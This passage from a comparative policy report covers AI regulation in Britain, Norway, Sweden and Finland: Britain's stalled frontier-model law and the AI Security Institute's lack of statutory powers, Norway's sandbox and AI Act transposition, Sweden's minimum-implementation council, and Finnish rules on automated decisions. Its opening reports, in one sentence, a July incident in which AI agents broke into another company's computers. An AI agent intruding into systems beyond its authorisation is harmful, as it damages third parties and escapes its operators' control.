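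An existing cyber security bill was the quickest way to legislate, and it was relevant because AI agents had broken into another company's computers in the July incident. On 14 October the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee said it would compare the protections proposed under the Bill with evidence from its inquiry, in which former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic had described leaving over safety concerns (*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026).

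Five weeks later, the committee still listed access to models, incident reporting and the power to stop among the gaps. This does not prove that the proposed clause is inadequate, because a clause cannot fill a gap until Parliament passes it and ministers bring it into force. But cyber security law protects networks and the services that run on them, so it is a poor fit for several other items on the list, such as a developer's liability to an injured person or the decision to publish a model's weights.

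### The AI Security Institute

Britain has one of the strongest groups of government specialists on frontier AI. The AI Security Institute (AISI) began in 2023 as a taskforce with £100 million, became the AI Safety Institute that November, and took its present name in February 2025. It tests models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking, and publishes research. Its staff recently found that two OpenAI models could defeat its hardest hacking test in five hours, according to *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models* (Constantin, 2026).

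No statute gives the institute power over developers. It cannot demand access to a model, compel a company to hand over documents, delay a release or impose a fine. When it finds something alarming, it can tell the company and ministers and publish the result, but no British law obliges the company to act on the finding.

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, companies voluntarily agreed to let governments test their models before release. The following year, the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee reported that the institute had been unable to access some developers' models, and asked the next government to name any developers that had refused (Rowe, *MPs on AI*). The institute's access has since improved, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind told MPs in October 2026 how they work with it, but the companies still decide what the institute sees and when.

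Companies may share an unfinished model more readily with the institute's scientists than with an inspector who could fine them. The institute could also hire researchers and start testing without waiting for Parliament. A future British regulator would inherit people who already know how to evaluate a frontier model, an advantage many EU governments lacked when the AI Act's deadlines arrived.

Officials fear that creating a regulator could cost AISI its early access to American models, according to a Guardian report cited by Constantin. The institute's dependence on companies' goodwill has thus become an argument against giving anyone legal power over them. If ministers accept this argument, legislation will look riskier each time voluntary access improves, because there will be more to lose.

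On 4 September, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Narayan about the July incident. In her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked what reporting requirements existed for such incidents and whether the government was considering new statutory ones.

### Reynolds's case against a British law

Speaking for the government on the BBC on 6 December, the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, said it was "not as easy" as passing a law and seeing AI's risks go away (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). He argued that Britain could lose access to frontier models if it legislated. He rejected a legal duty to have models independently tested before release, and said no single country could pass such a law on its own.

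Some of Reynolds's claims are stronger than others. Britain cannot stop an American or Chinese company from training a dangerous model at home, and a model released there could harm people in Britain whatever Parliament decides. Reynolds is right that a British law would be no substitute for international rules, which would work better.

A British law could still achieve something. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain, as it does for other imported products. Several of the gaps the committee identified could be closed without the kind of foreign co-operation Reynolds described. Parliament could require companies selling models in Britain to report serious incidents there, and protect British employees who raise the alarm. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so it is an exaggeration to say that Britain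 would have rules and nobody to regulate.

The threat to access deserves more attention. A company could refuse to sell its best model in Britain, which would hurt British businesses, or it could keep selling but stop giving AISI early versions, which would weaken the country's early warning of new dangers. Britain's economy is less than a fifth the size of the EU's, so a company would give up much less by leaving Britain than by leaving the EU.

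The EU is the closest test, and so far companies have not left it over its rules on general-purpose models. Anthropic agreed to give the Commission access to Mythos shortly before the enforcement powers began, and both Anthropic and OpenAI later replied to formal requests. This evidence covers only a few months and a much bigger market than Britain's, and companies may behave differently once the Commission starts issuing fines. Still, it suggests that the prospect of legal powers can increase regulators' access to models as well as reduce it.

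The risk that companies will avoid Britain depends on which duty Parliament imposes. Compulsory testing before release could delay a launch, giving a company a reason to launch in Britain last. Incident reporting costs little and delays nothing. Reynolds's reasoning is therefore strongest against compulsory testing, and it would take separate evidence to show that a company would abandon the British market because it had to report a serious accident.

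In the week before the interview, Blaise Metreweli, the head of the foreign intelligence service MI6, called for testing before release to become the norm. A norm can be voluntary, so she did not directly contradict Reynolds. But if companies ignore it, the government will have to either accept that or make testing a legal requirement.

### Did the growth agenda push out the frontier law?

The timing gives some support to the idea that it did. In 2024 the government promised rules for frontier developers. In 2026 its legislative programme offered a bill to relax rules for AI products. *UK legislative plan keeps AI focus on growth* (Figueiredo, 2026) notes that the programme left the broader regulation of AI unresolved. By September 2026 the AI minister worked partly in the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, which is also responsible for the Regulating for Growth Bill.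 Its secretary of state, Reynolds, has to both promote AI investment and decide whether to regulate the companies making it.

But ministers do not appear to have introduced either the growth Bill or the frontier law, so the Bill cannot have taken the law's place in Parliament's timetable. The frontier law had also stalled before DSIT proposed the Lab. In February 2025 the Guardian reported, citing three Labour sources, that ministers had postponed a planned AI bill to align with Donald Trump's new administration. That month Britain joined the United States in declining to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, where the US vice-president, JD Vance, criticised foreign regulation of American technology companies. In September 2025 the two governments signed a technology agreement that favoured "pro-innovation" AI policy.

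American pressure therefore explains the original delay better than the sandbox plans do. It also fits Reynolds's reasoning in December 2026, which was about access to American models and competition between the United States and China. He did not argue that a frontier law would conflict with sandboxes or the growth duty.

Domestic disputes probably contributed. In 2025 ministers were arguing with the House of Lords over whether AI companies could train models on copyrighted work without permission. They then began to speak of a broader AI bill covering both copyright and safety, which would take longer to write and attract more opponents than a short law on a few developers. Disagreement between departments is harder to establish, because ministers settle such arguments in private. Before the reorganisation, three departments had a stake in the outcome, because the science department was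 responsible for AI, the business department led on regulatory reform and the Treasury led on growth.

Growth policy may still have influenced the decision indirectly. Ministers who want American companies to build data centres and open offices in Britain have a reason to avoid offending them, which also makes pressure from Washington more effective. The Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded in September that the government's approach to AI had focused on the benefits for growth, although it had also taken important steps on risks to national security. AISI's work fits that description, since the government has funded expertise on the most dangerous models while avoiding duties that their developers might resent.

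A future government could test the displacement theory fairly easily by passing the growth Bill, with its sandboxes, and in the same session requiring frontier developers to report serious incidents. The design of the AI Growth Lab doesn't prevent this. DSIT suggested that a central Lab should draw on AISI's knowledge of advanced AI, and a trial of products built on frontier models would be safer if its supervisors knew about the models' recent failures.

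## Norway: a parliamentary motion for sandboxes and a legal clean-up

In Britain, the promised law on frontier models stalled while ministers worked on sandboxes. In Norway, the largest opposition party, the Conservatives (Høyre), asked for both looser and stricter measures in a single motion. Linda Hofstad Helleland and five colleagues tabled the motion, Document 8:46 S, on 23 November 2023 (Stortinget, 2023). It contained 20 proposals and followed a party policy paper, *Neste steg for kunstig intelligens*, which has sections on both a legal review and supervision.

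### What the motion asked for

The first proposal was the "digital legal wash", the survey of laws that are unclear when applied to AI. The government would have looked especially at transparency, legal certainty, privacy and consumer rights, and reported the results to the Storting. Despite its name, the proposal would not have repealed anything. The survey could have led to looser or stricter rules, because an unclear law can deter a company that is afraid of breaking it and can also fail a customer who wants to rely on it against the company.

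The lawyers' association Juristforbundet (2024) told the committee handling the motion that it was very pleased with this proposal. Tekna (2024), a union for science and technology graduates with more than 105,000 members, supported all 20 proposals and agreed with the Conservatives that AI needed regulation and supervision.

The second proposal asked the government to study ways of approving AI systems whose errors could be very serious but whose benefits could be unusually large. The Conservative, Socialist Left and Red members shared the reasoning given in Stortinget's committee report. One company often builds a general model, a second adapts it and a third sells the finished product. If a failure could be catastrophic, the later companies may refuse liability, which leaves the first company with all of it and may discourage it from offering the model.

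The members suggested regulating high-risk AI in a similar way to medicines, with driverless vehicles as a natural place to start. A drug company must document side effects before sale, but its liability is limited once the authorities approve the drug. Such a scheme for AI would add a safeguard, because dangerous systems would need testing and approval before release. It would also remove a barrier, because approval would protect developers from some later claims. Whether the public benefited would depend on the quality of the tests, which the motion left to the government's study.

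The third proposal asked for regulatory sandboxes for AI and other digital technology, including a separate one for health technology. It did not specify whether participants would receive exemptions or only advice.

The Conservatives also wanted an independent AI council, modelled on Norway's Biotechnology Council, to advise on questions of principle and responsible use. The party had set aside 10 million kroner for it in its alternative budget for 2024. Conservative committee members thought the council's expertise could later form the basis for a supervisor of algorithms with powers set out in law. The party also called for better cooperation between existing supervisors. Although it wanted to remove obstacles to AI, it asked for a plan to bring the EU AI Act, Europe's strictest AI rules, into Norwegian law as quickly as possible.

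### The parties' positions

The governing parties, Labour and the Centre Party, did not object to most of the ideas. They relied on a letter of 12 January 2024 from the digitalisation minister, Karianne Tung, and argued that the government was already doing the work or considering it for a new digitalisation strategy. Rune Støstad, who presented the case for the committee, told the chamber there was no reason to adopt such proposals again, according to Stortinget's *Stortingstidende* (2024), the official record of debates.

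Tung rejected the legal clean-up. She wrote that Norwegian law was mostly technology-neutral, so it applied whether or not somebody used AI, and that a single review could not solve the remaining problems. A government working group had recommended that each sector deal with gaps as they appeared. The group acknowledged one possible gap, a lack of legal authority to collect and use personal data to develop AI.

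The Socialist Left and Red parties put more weight on rights. They warned that the authorities might introduce AI faster than the state could protect people, and pointed to the public sector's legal duty to promote equality and prevent discrimination. They wanted democratic control over the technology and over ownership of the data fed into it. Both considered a new council unnecessary, because the Norwegian Board of Technology had advised parliament on such questions since 2000, and the data protection, consumer, media and equality bodies were following AI in their own fields.

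The two parties differed on the rest of the motion. Red backed 13 of the 19 proposals that reached a vote, including the legal wash and the approval methods. Its spokesman, Tobias Drevland Lund, recalled that the governing parties had refused a general white paper on AI in January because they preferred specific policies in specific fields. He saw the Conservative proposals as an answer to that. The Socialist Left backed only eight. Birgit Oline Kjerstad said that the more she worked on the case, the more of it she found was already under way.

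The Progress Party wanted Norway to regulate AI together with its allies. Its members had earlier joined the Conservatives in calling for a legal clean-up in Stortinget's *Innstilling fra justiskomiteen om Representantforslag fra stortingsrepresentantene Alfred Jens Bjørlo*, a committee report on a similar motion from the Liberals, but the party did not vote for one in March 2024.

### The vote

The Storting voted on 19 March 2024 and adopted none of the proposals. One of the original 20, a ban on helping foreign intelligence services with influence operations, had already been dropped, and the government had put forward its own bill on the subject. The counts are from Stortinget's *Stortingstidende* (2024) for that day.

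| Proposal | Parties that moved it | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official report on generative AI's effects on copyright, media and democracy | Conservatives, Socialist Left, Red | 40 | 59 |
| Digital legal wash | Conservatives, Red | 32 | 67 |
| Better cooperation between supervisors | Conservatives, Red | 32 | 67 |
| Approval methods for systems with very serious risks | Conservatives, Red | 30 | 68 |
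| Sandboxes, including one for health technology | Conservatives | 27 | 72 |
| Independent AI council | Conservatives | 25 | 74 |

The figures are a rough guide to opinion on each proposal, because members voted on several at a time. The sandboxes, for example, shared a vote with requests for an assessment of the AI Act and a strategy on EU digital funding. Even so, the sandboxes and the council received the least support of the six proposals, and the one to investigate harm to artists, the media and democracy received the most.

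The motion therefore gave the government no instruction, so it cannot have weakened Norwegian oversight. It is more useful for testing the government's claim that the work was already under way.

### Why the health sandbox would have needed EU law

Tung's letter also gives the government's reasons for not wanting a health sandbox with exemptions. The health ministry advised against one, and changing Norwegian law would not have been enough to create it. Norway is outside the EU but belongs to the European Economic Area (EEA), which extends most single-market law to it. EEA rules on medicines and medical devices are almost entirely harmonised, so Norway could suspend them for a trial only if EEA law allowed it, which at the time it did not. Britain has more freedom to rewrite its device rules.

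Norway instead offered legal advice to developers of health AI. They could apply for a meeting with lawyers from the Directorate of Health, the medicines agency and the Board of Health Supervision, and get one agreed interpretation of several laws. The agencies also learned where the rules were unclear and which subjects needed written guidance.

Norwegian law already contained one exemption for health AI. Under the Health Personnel Act, the Directorate of Health can release patient records for developing and using tools that support clinical decisions, despite the duty of confidentiality. A developer must apply and state a specific purpose. The directorate normally grants permission for a limited time and can renew or change it as experience with the tool grows. The exemption gives developers a way around a major obstacle, the lack of access to data, and leaves the product's safety requirements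 unchanged. It also meets part of the demand behind the sandbox proposal, without the broad power British ministers want to set aside statutes.

### The Data Protection Authority's sandbox

Tung told the Storting that Norwegians usually understand a regulatory sandbox as an "extended guidance service". She was describing the guidance sandbox that the Data Protection Authority (Datatilsynet) set up in 2020. In January 2024, according to Tung, Norway was the only EEA country with practical experience of such a scheme.

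The authority invites applications and picks a few projects at a time. In the first round it chose four from 25. A project must use AI, offer something new that benefits individuals or society, and raise a question on which the authority's advice would make a difference. The authority and the participant then agree a plan, work through the legal questions over several months and publish a report. Unlike a private consultation, this lets other organisations with the same problem read the authority's reasoning.

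One of the first four projects came from NAV, the national labour and welfare agency. When an employee is on long-term sick leave, NAV must call a meeting with the employee and employer within 26 weeks, unless one is clearly unnecessary. Caseworkers have to judge in advance who will still be off work by then. NAV wanted a machine learning model to predict this, so it could avoid pointless meetings and concentrate on people who needed help.

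The authority and NAV distinguished between two uses of personal data. NAV probably had sufficient legal authority to use a finished model to support a caseworker's decision. Its legal authority to train the model was much less certain, because training required the records of many people who had already returned to work and would not benefit from its predictions.

They also considered fairness and human control. NAV would need to check whether the model made worse predictions for some groups, but the check could require sensitive information about those groups. Caseworkers would need to understand why the model gave a particular answer, or they would have no real basis for overruling it.

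Advice could clarify the first question but not resolve the second, since only lawmakers can give a public agency clearer authority to use people's records. The government's working group later acknowledged this gap. The project supports part of the Conservatives' case for a legal wash, because a sandbox reveals unclear laws only in the projects it admits. It also supports Tung's view that the problems differ between sectors, because the difficulty lay in the laws governing NAV.

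The consultancy Agenda Kaupang evaluated the sandbox in 2023 and was broadly positive. The evaluation is good evidence that the advice was useful, but it did not measure whether people whose data the projects used were better protected afterwards. The clearest evidence of effects beyond the participants is in the justice committee's report on the Liberal motion. The committee's majority, from Labour, the Centre Party and the Progress Party, valued the scheme mainly for its published assessments. It also noted that the authority worked with the Norwegian Digitalisation Agency to include lessons from the sandbox in the agency's general guidance on AI. Sandboxes usually lead to changes in guidance, but the NAV project also identified a possible need to change the law.

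The sandbox does not seem to have made the authority reluctant to enforce the law. In 2021 it fined the dating app Grindr 65 million kroner for sharing users' data without valid consent. In 2023 it temporarily banned Meta from targeting advertising at Norwegian users based on their behaviour, and fined the company a million kroner a day for not complying. But both were large foreign firms outside the sandbox, and the authority might treat a former participant differently. The sandbox may also have used staff who would otherwise have carried out inspections.

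### The Norwegian AI Act

The government's claim that the work was under way depended heavily on the EU AI Act. EU legislation binds people in Norway only after the EEA states have added it to the EEA Agreement and Norway has put it into national law. The government wanted the Act to take effect in Norway at the same time as in the EU, and a majority of the justice committee endorsed this aim. Tung expected a study of how to organise supervision to be ready by the summer of 2024.

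The government missed that aim. In March 2025 it chose the Norwegian Communications Authority (Nkom), which regulates telecoms, to coordinate supervision. The government published a draft law for consultation only on 30 June, nearly five months after the EU's first bans took effect.

The draft would make the EU regulation Norwegian law. Nkom would coordinate, while sector regulators would supervise AI in their own fields, much as Tung had foreseen in her letter. This avoids creating a new agency and relies on regulators that already know the products and the firms. However, a person harmed by an AI system may have to find out which of several bodies is responsible. The Conservatives' rejected proposal on cooperation between supervisors would have been relevant here.

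Nearly 150 organisations and individuals responded to the consultation. The Data Protection Authority asked for stronger safeguards than the draft contained. Its view deserves particular attention because it had spent more than four years advising AI projects and evidently still did not favour looser rules. But it also enforces privacy law, which gives it an institutional reason to want more protection, so its request alone does not show that the draft was too weak.

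The government had hoped that the law would take effect in late summer 2026, but it has been delayed. Until the law is in force, Nkom cannot use the AI Act to demand documents, order changes or impose fines. The EU has postponed its high-risk duties to December 2027, so Norway may still be ready for those on time. The bans and most of the transparency duties already apply in the EU, but people in Norway do not yet have those protections.

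Norwegian law provides some of the same protection. An employer that used emotion recognition on its staff could still breach data protection or employment law, and the Data Protection Authority could order it to stop. But the authority would have to show that the particular use of personal data was unlawful, whereas the AI Act bans the practice in workplaces, with narrow exceptions for medical and safety reasons. Norwegian companies that sell AI in the EU must meet the EU's rules anyway, so customers in Norway get some indirect protection if they buy the same product.

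### Experience in one agency, coordination in another

The government also announced KI-Norge ("AI Norway") in March 2025, a centre within the Digitalisation Agency that promotes responsible use of AI and is meant to provide a sandbox where Norwegian organisations can develop and test systems. It does some of the guidance work that the Conservatives wanted from an AI council, but it is not the independent adviser they proposed, because it is part of a government agency charged with increasing the use of digital technology.

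Under the new arrangement, Nkom will coordinate enforcement and KI-Norge will help organisations adopt AI. The Data Protection Authority has the longest sandbox experience. One advantage of separating promotion from enforcement is that the officials who help a firm launch a product will not later decide whether to fine it. But Nkom will benefit from what the Data Protection Authority has learned only if the two share staff, case files or a common method for inspections.

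The experience also covers only part of what the supervisors will need. The Data Protection Authority has its own method for inspecting algorithms under privacy law, and its projects dealt with legal authority, fairness and explanations, which also matter under the AI Act. Unlike Spain's pilot, however, the projects did not test the Act's full requirements for high-risk systems. A Norwegian inspector could therefore draw on a good deal of practice in judging how an AI system uses personal data, but much less in judging whether an AI safety component in a machine is reliable, for example.

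Norway's sandbox prepared one supervisor, which already had strong powers. The slow passage of the AI Act has mainly affected the other supervisors. There is no evidence in the record that the sandbox caused the delay, since the sandbox began years before the Act existed and the government treated the two as complementary. The more likely causes are the extra steps that EEA membership requires and the time the government took to choose supervisors, which it did a year after telling the Storting that it was well prepared.

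## Sweden: a strategy to go no further than EU rules require

The EU AI Act binds Swedish companies and agencies directly because Sweden is an EU member, whereas Norway still has to bring the Act into national law. Swedish governments have tried to keep national law from adding to EU rules and to persuade the EU to slow down.

The current policy began in December 2023, when the government appointed an AI Commission under Carl-Henric Svanberg, a former chief executive of the telecoms company Ericsson. The commission's deadline was July 2025, but it delivered its roadmap on 26 November 2024 (AI-kommissionen, 2025). It listed limits on data sharing between public bodies among the legal obstacles to AI. Swedish public records are unusually complete, but national agencies, 21 regions and 290 municipalities each keep their own.

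### A barrier between two hospitals

A heart failure project shows how these limits work. Sahlgrenska University Hospital in Gothenburg and the neighbouring health service, Region Halland, wanted to predict which heart failure patients would be readmitted within 30 days. They took the idea to the data protection regulator, the Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection (IMY), which made it the first project in its sandbox and reported on it in 2023.

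A model of this kind learns better from more patients, so the simplest plan would be to pool both sets of records. But because the two health services belong to different regions, they are separate public authorities, and Swedish secrecy law treats a transfer between them as a disclosure. The law keeps a patient's record secret unless it is clear that disclosing it would not harm the patient or people close to them. It makes exceptions, such as for treating a patient, but training a model does not treat the people whose records it uses. Hospitals also need a legal basis under EU data protection law to use health data for a new purpose.

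To get around this, the two services explored federated learning. Each trains the model on its own patients' data and shares only the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions. The harder legal question is whether sharing the parameters could also count as disclosing patient data, since someone may be able to work out facts about individual patients from a trained model.

As with NAV's model in Norway, the regulator could advise, but only parliament (in Sweden, the Riksdag) could change the law. The effect on patients would depend on how the Riksdag wrote the exception. If it covered only coded records and one clinical purpose, patients would give up little privacy, but a general permission to share data for AI might let other agencies use what people had told their doctors in confidence.

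The day after the commission delivered its roadmap, the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet and the non-profit newsroom Lighthouse Reports reported that the Social Insurance Agency's fraud detection system disproportionately selected women, people with foreign backgrounds and people on low incomes for investigation. The government has since asked this agency and the Tax Agency to build a shared "AI workshop" for the public sector, according to its *Action plan for Sweden's AI Strategy*.

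EU law may eventually solve the hospitals' problem. The European Health Data Space regulation will let developers apply to use health records in a secure environment for purposes that include training algorithms. Most of these rules apply from 2029, and Swedish proposals on them are due in 2026 under the action plan.

### The strategy of February 2026

The government used the roadmap as a basis for its first comprehensive AI strategy, which it presented in February 2026. It aims to make Sweden one of the world's top ten AI nations. *Sweden's AI Strategy* (Government of Sweden, 2026) calls for AI rules that are simple, predictable and technology-neutral but still protect privacy, copyright and public security.

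The accompanying action plan implements this with fairly modest measures. A simplification council looks for ways to cut the cost of existing rules for companies. The Agency for Economic and Regional Growth is improving its guidance on permits and approvals. Ministers also want laws in machine-readable form, so that companies can use software to find the rules that apply to them.

The government planned to propose an interoperability act in 2026. Interoperability rules help agencies' computer systems exchange data, but the two hospitals' problem was getting permission to share it. The Swedish Ministry of Finance's *Sweden's first comprehensive AI strategy aims for top-10 ranking* describes the law more broadly, as a way to make data sharing between agencies easier. Unless the law also changes the secrecy rules, projects like the hospitals' will gain little from it.

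The strategy describes sandboxes as places to test products during "derogations or temporary exemptions from certain rules". It also mentions guidance, which is what Sweden's sandboxes have offered so far. The action plan increases IMY's funding so that it can keep developing its sandbox, whose stated purpose is to help public bodies use AI.

### How the ceiling works

The action plan also lists an implementation council, which the government had set up in May 2024. The council's terms of reference, the Government of Sweden's *An implementation council for implementation of EU legal instruments* (2024), give it the job of helping ministers avoid implementing EU law "above a minimum level". In its 2018–2019 session, the Riksdag had already asked ministers to implement EU directives at the minimum level as a starting point, and to report the effects on business clearly whenever they went further.

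The council is meant to work in the following way:

1. While the EU is still preparing a law, the council tells the government how it could affect Swedish companies, so that ministers can use the analysis in negotiations.
2. Within four weeks of the law's publication, the council recommends how Sweden should implement it. It identifies where the law leaves governments a choice and estimates what a stricter choice would cost companies.
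3. The government decides. It can go beyond the minimum, but it is supposed to justify doing so.

National additions are therefore presumed unjustified, although ministers can overturn the presumption. The council must respect the aim of the EU law, and its recommendations are not binding. But its analysis is one-sided by design, because it is asked to estimate companies' costs but not what the public would gain from a stricter rule. Its members must include people from business and may include academics, but the terms mention no seats for unions, consumers or patients.

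Sweden's policy of going no further than EU rules require matters most for directives, which set goals that each country must write into its own law, often with freedom to do more. The AI Act is a regulation and leaves countries little room to add requirements for AI products. Governments may still adopt stronger protections for workers when employers use AI, and they may decide whether regulators can fine public bodies.

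Suppose a minister wanted an outside check on any AI system that scores employees' performance. EU law would probably allow this as a protection for workers. Under the Swedish approach, the minister would first have to explain why the EU's rules were insufficient and what the check would cost employers. If the minister failed to persuade colleagues, Swedish workers would have only the protection in EU rules, and would lose some of it if the EU later weakened those rules.

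Sweden does not show the same restraint when EU law lets a government expand its own use of AI. The AI Act bans police from using real-time facial recognition in public places unless a country passes a law allowing it for certain serious purposes. Sweden could do the minimum by passing no such law, but the action plan includes a proposed act that would let the police and the Security Service use the technology to combat crime. There may be good reasons for this, but it shows that the ceiling limits burdens on companies and does not commit Sweden to adding as little as possible to EU law.

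### The call to pause the AI Act

Because Sweden aims to go no further than EU rules require, it has a strong interest in what the EU decides. In June 2025, shortly before an EU summit, Prime Minister Ulf Kristersson told members of the Riksdag that the AI Act was confusing because it would take effect before common standards existed. He wanted the EU to pause it.

The 2026 strategy repeats the argument. In the foreword, Kristersson and the minister for public administration, Erik Slottner, write that Sweden is working to delay new AI legislation until "the right standards are in place". They also credit Swedish proposals with influencing the Commission's digital omnibus proposals of late 2025.

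Sweden's contribution to the resulting delay is hard to measure because others also wanted one. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, signed an open letter asking for a two-year pause, and other governments also sought a delay. Sweden's argument had merit, since late standards were a problem. But Sweden was asking the EU to postpone protections while its own presumption against national additions made it less likely to fill the gap.

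### What the official inquiry proposed

Swedish policy on supervision was stricter than the strategy might suggest. In September 2024 the government appointed an inquiry into the changes to Swedish law that the AI Act required. The inquiry presented its report on 6 October 2025, and the Swedish Ministry of Finance's *Överlämning av utredningen om AI-förordningen* (2025) summarises it. The inquiry proposed "only necessary regulation", in the form of a short act and ordinance to supplement the EU text from 2 August 2026.

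Eleven authorities would supervise AI in their own fields, coordinated by the Post and Telecom Authority (PTS). They could issue orders, reprimand offenders and impose fines. PTS would also run the AI Act sandbox and bring in other regulators for particular projects. The inquiry called for new secrecy rules to protect what companies reveal in the sandbox.

The inquiry went beyond the EU minimum by allowing fines for public bodies, which EU law leaves each country to decide. It capped the fines and exempted courts' judicial work. Public bodies use AI in some of the Act's most sensitive fields, such as policing, migration and welfare.

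Swedish regulators had already penalised uses of AI under data protection law. In 2019 IMY's predecessor fined a school board in Skellefteå 200,000 kronor for using facial recognition to record pupils' attendance. In 2021 IMY fined the police 2.5 million kronor for using Clearview AI, an app that identifies people from photographs collected online. These completed investigations and fines are better evidence of oversight than any planned power.

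### The arguments over the inquiry's plan

The technology industry welcomed the inquiry's restraint. TechSverige, which had warned against special Swedish requirements, expected that having no national additions would improve competitiveness "at least to some extent". It was also pleased that PTS would have the main responsibility, because this would keep digital matters together.

Its argument is strongest for companies that sell the same product in many countries, since each national difference in the rules means more legal work. But the AI Act already prevents most such differences, so going no further than EU rules require saves these companies less than it might under a directive. The argument does not apply to fines on public bodies, which add nothing to the cost of selling software abroad.

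In *Anpassningar till AI-förordningen* (2026), SKR, the association of municipalities and regions, asked the government to consider dropping those fines. Such fines take money from the budget of the body that broke the law, even if, as critics often say, they only move taxpayers' money from one public account to another. Residents can also learn from a published decision what went wrong.

The Equality Ombudsman, who enforces Sweden's discrimination law, largely supported the inquiry but found its perspective too narrow. Diskrimineringsombudsmannen's *Yttrande över Anpassningar till AI-förordningen* points out that one reason for the AI Act was to prevent discrimination, especially at work. The Ombudsman would have liked both the inquiry's instructions and its report to address discrimination more clearly. This criticism fits Sweden's strategy, because officials who ask only what EU law requires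 have little reason to ask whether Swedish job applicants need more protection.

The National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), a government agency that promotes open trade, was worried about coordination among the many supervisors. In *Remiss av SOU 2025:101, betänkandet Anpassningar till AI-förordningen* (2026), it asked for clearer direction of the supervisors and a later evaluation of the arrangement. This would benefit companies as much as the public, because two supervisors might otherwise interpret the same duty differently.

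Groups representing the people affected could also comment, including the professional union Akavia, with 145,000 members, and Funktionsrätt Sverige, a federation of 54 disability organisations. But they responded to a finished report, whereas the implementation council gives business a permanent channel that opens before the EU adopts a law.

### Money for supervision

The 2026 budget included about half a billion kronor a year until 2030 for AI and data, including the AI workshop, the sandbox and AI in healthcare. According to MLex's *Sweden's privacy watchdog to see budget increase for AI Act duties* (2026), the government also proposed in April 2026 an extra 1 million kronor for IMY's new supervisory duties, which include AI in law enforcement; this would pay for roughly one official.

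The comparison is a little unfair to the government, because IMY already has staff who can inspect AI systems, and the half billion pays for computers as well as people. Still, IMY would supervise biometric systems and the use of AI in policing, migration and the courts, at a time when ministers wanted the police to use facial recognition more. SKR stressed that PTS, too, would need enough resources for its new role.

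### Temporary supervisors and a new government

The supplementary act does not appear to have passed by early December 2026, four months after its planned start. As a temporary measure, the government instructed five agencies on 4 June to act as Sweden's authorities under the AI Act (Government of Sweden, *Uppdrag att vara nationella behöriga myndigheter enligt AI-förordningen*, 2026). Four of them supervise AI systems: PTS, IMY, the financial regulator and the Medical Products Agency. The fifth, Swedac, approves the bodies that certify products.

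The decision left out seven of the eleven supervisors that the inquiry had proposed, including the Work Environment Authority, which was to cover machinery. This has little immediate effect, since the duties for AI in products do not begin until August 2028. The lack of a Swedish act matters more, because a government instruction can give an agency a task, but new fines on companies generally require an act of the Riksdag. The AI Act's bans and most of its transparency duties already apply in Sweden, but without one the national means of enforcing them are weaker. IMY can still impose fines under data protection law.

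The instruction also expires on 31 December 2026, seven months before the EU's deadline for opening the sandbox that PTS must set up. The government may have expected a permanent law before the instruction expired, but the election on 13 September led to more than two months of negotiations. The four opposition parties won 176 seats to the governing side's 173 but could not agree on a government. One of them, the Centre Party, then joined Kristersson, and the Riksdag confirmed him for another term on 30 November, according to Xinhua's *Swedish PM unveils new gov't, outlines policy agenda* (2026).

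The new coalition has not changed the policy. Its programme, Moderaterna's *En samarbetsregering för tillväxt och välfärd* (2026), promises "an offensive agenda for AI" and simpler rules for companies. In July, under the previous government, the Government of Sweden's *Tilläggsdirektiv till Implementeringsrådet* (2026) extended the implementation council's work by three years, to the end of 2030.

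Responsibility for AI, however, has moved from Slottner at the Ministry of Finance to the new business minister, Elisabeth Thand Ringqvist of the Centre Party. She considers AI the government's most important issue, alongside cutting emissions, and wants it to shape all of the government's work, according to *Nya näringsministern* (Cavling, 2026). Her ambition could speed up the overdue act, but like Britain's business secretary, she also has to promote growth.

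The government can extend the agencies' instruction by itself before the end of December. Passing the act will be harder because the four governing parties hold only 136 of the Riksdag's 349 seats and will need other parties to support it or abstain.

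## Finland: legalising automated decisions on conditions

The two Swedish health services were wary of pooling their patient records because the law did not clearly allow it. Finnish agencies faced a similar gap in the law but automated their decisions anyway. By 2019 the Tax Administration was issuing decisions by software on a large scale, although no general statute set out when an agency could automate a decision.

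Two sets of rules made automated decisions a problem. EU data protection law gives people the right not to be subject to a decision made entirely by software if it affects them legally or in a similarly serious way. A country can allow such decisions by statute, but the statute must protect the people concerned. Section 118 of Finland's constitution makes officials responsible for the lawfulness of their actions. Someone harmed by an unlawful official act can seek the official's prosecution as well as compensation. If software rejects an application that no official has seen, it is unclear whom to prosecute.

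### A committee with a veto

Finland's Constitutional Law Committee (Perustuslakivaliokunta), made up of members of parliament, examines bills before they pass. The country has no constitutional court. If the committee finds that a bill conflicts with the constitution, parliament must either amend the bill or pass it by the procedure for constitutional changes, which normally takes a two-thirds majority after an election. Governments rarely have those votes, so they usually amend the bill.

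In 2018 the government proposed a law on personal data in immigration administration that would have let the Finnish Immigration Service automate some of its decisions. Parliament's Constitutional Law Committee (Perustuslakivaliokunta) objected in *Valiokunnan lausunto PeVL 62/2018 vp* (2018), and the bill lapsed at the 2019 election. The next government introduced a revised bill. After taking evidence from six legal scholars, the committee repeated its criticism in *Valiokunnan lausunto PeVL 7/2019 vp* (2019) that the rules for sharing data between authorities were unclear. It said the bill could pass as an ordinary law only if these rules were made clearer, and warned that the government might have to give up the bill's basic model.

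In both years the committee was troubled by the automated decisions because it could not see how they fitted with good administration and official liability. It had met similar clauses in other bills, including one on patient insurance. The committee asked for a general review of the law and an end to sector-by-sector proposals, according to a Justice Ministry study, *Automaattiseen päätöksentekoon liittyvät yleislainsäädännön sääntelytarpeet* (2020).

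The parliamentary ombudsman's office, which monitors whether authorities follow the law, reached a similar conclusion about the Tax Administration. In November 2019 Maija Sakslin, a deputy ombudsman, found that the agency had adopted automation widely without a proper legal review. She called this regrettable and said the government should promptly examine whether legislation was needed, according to her later statement (Eduskunnan oikeusasiamiehen kanslia 2022).

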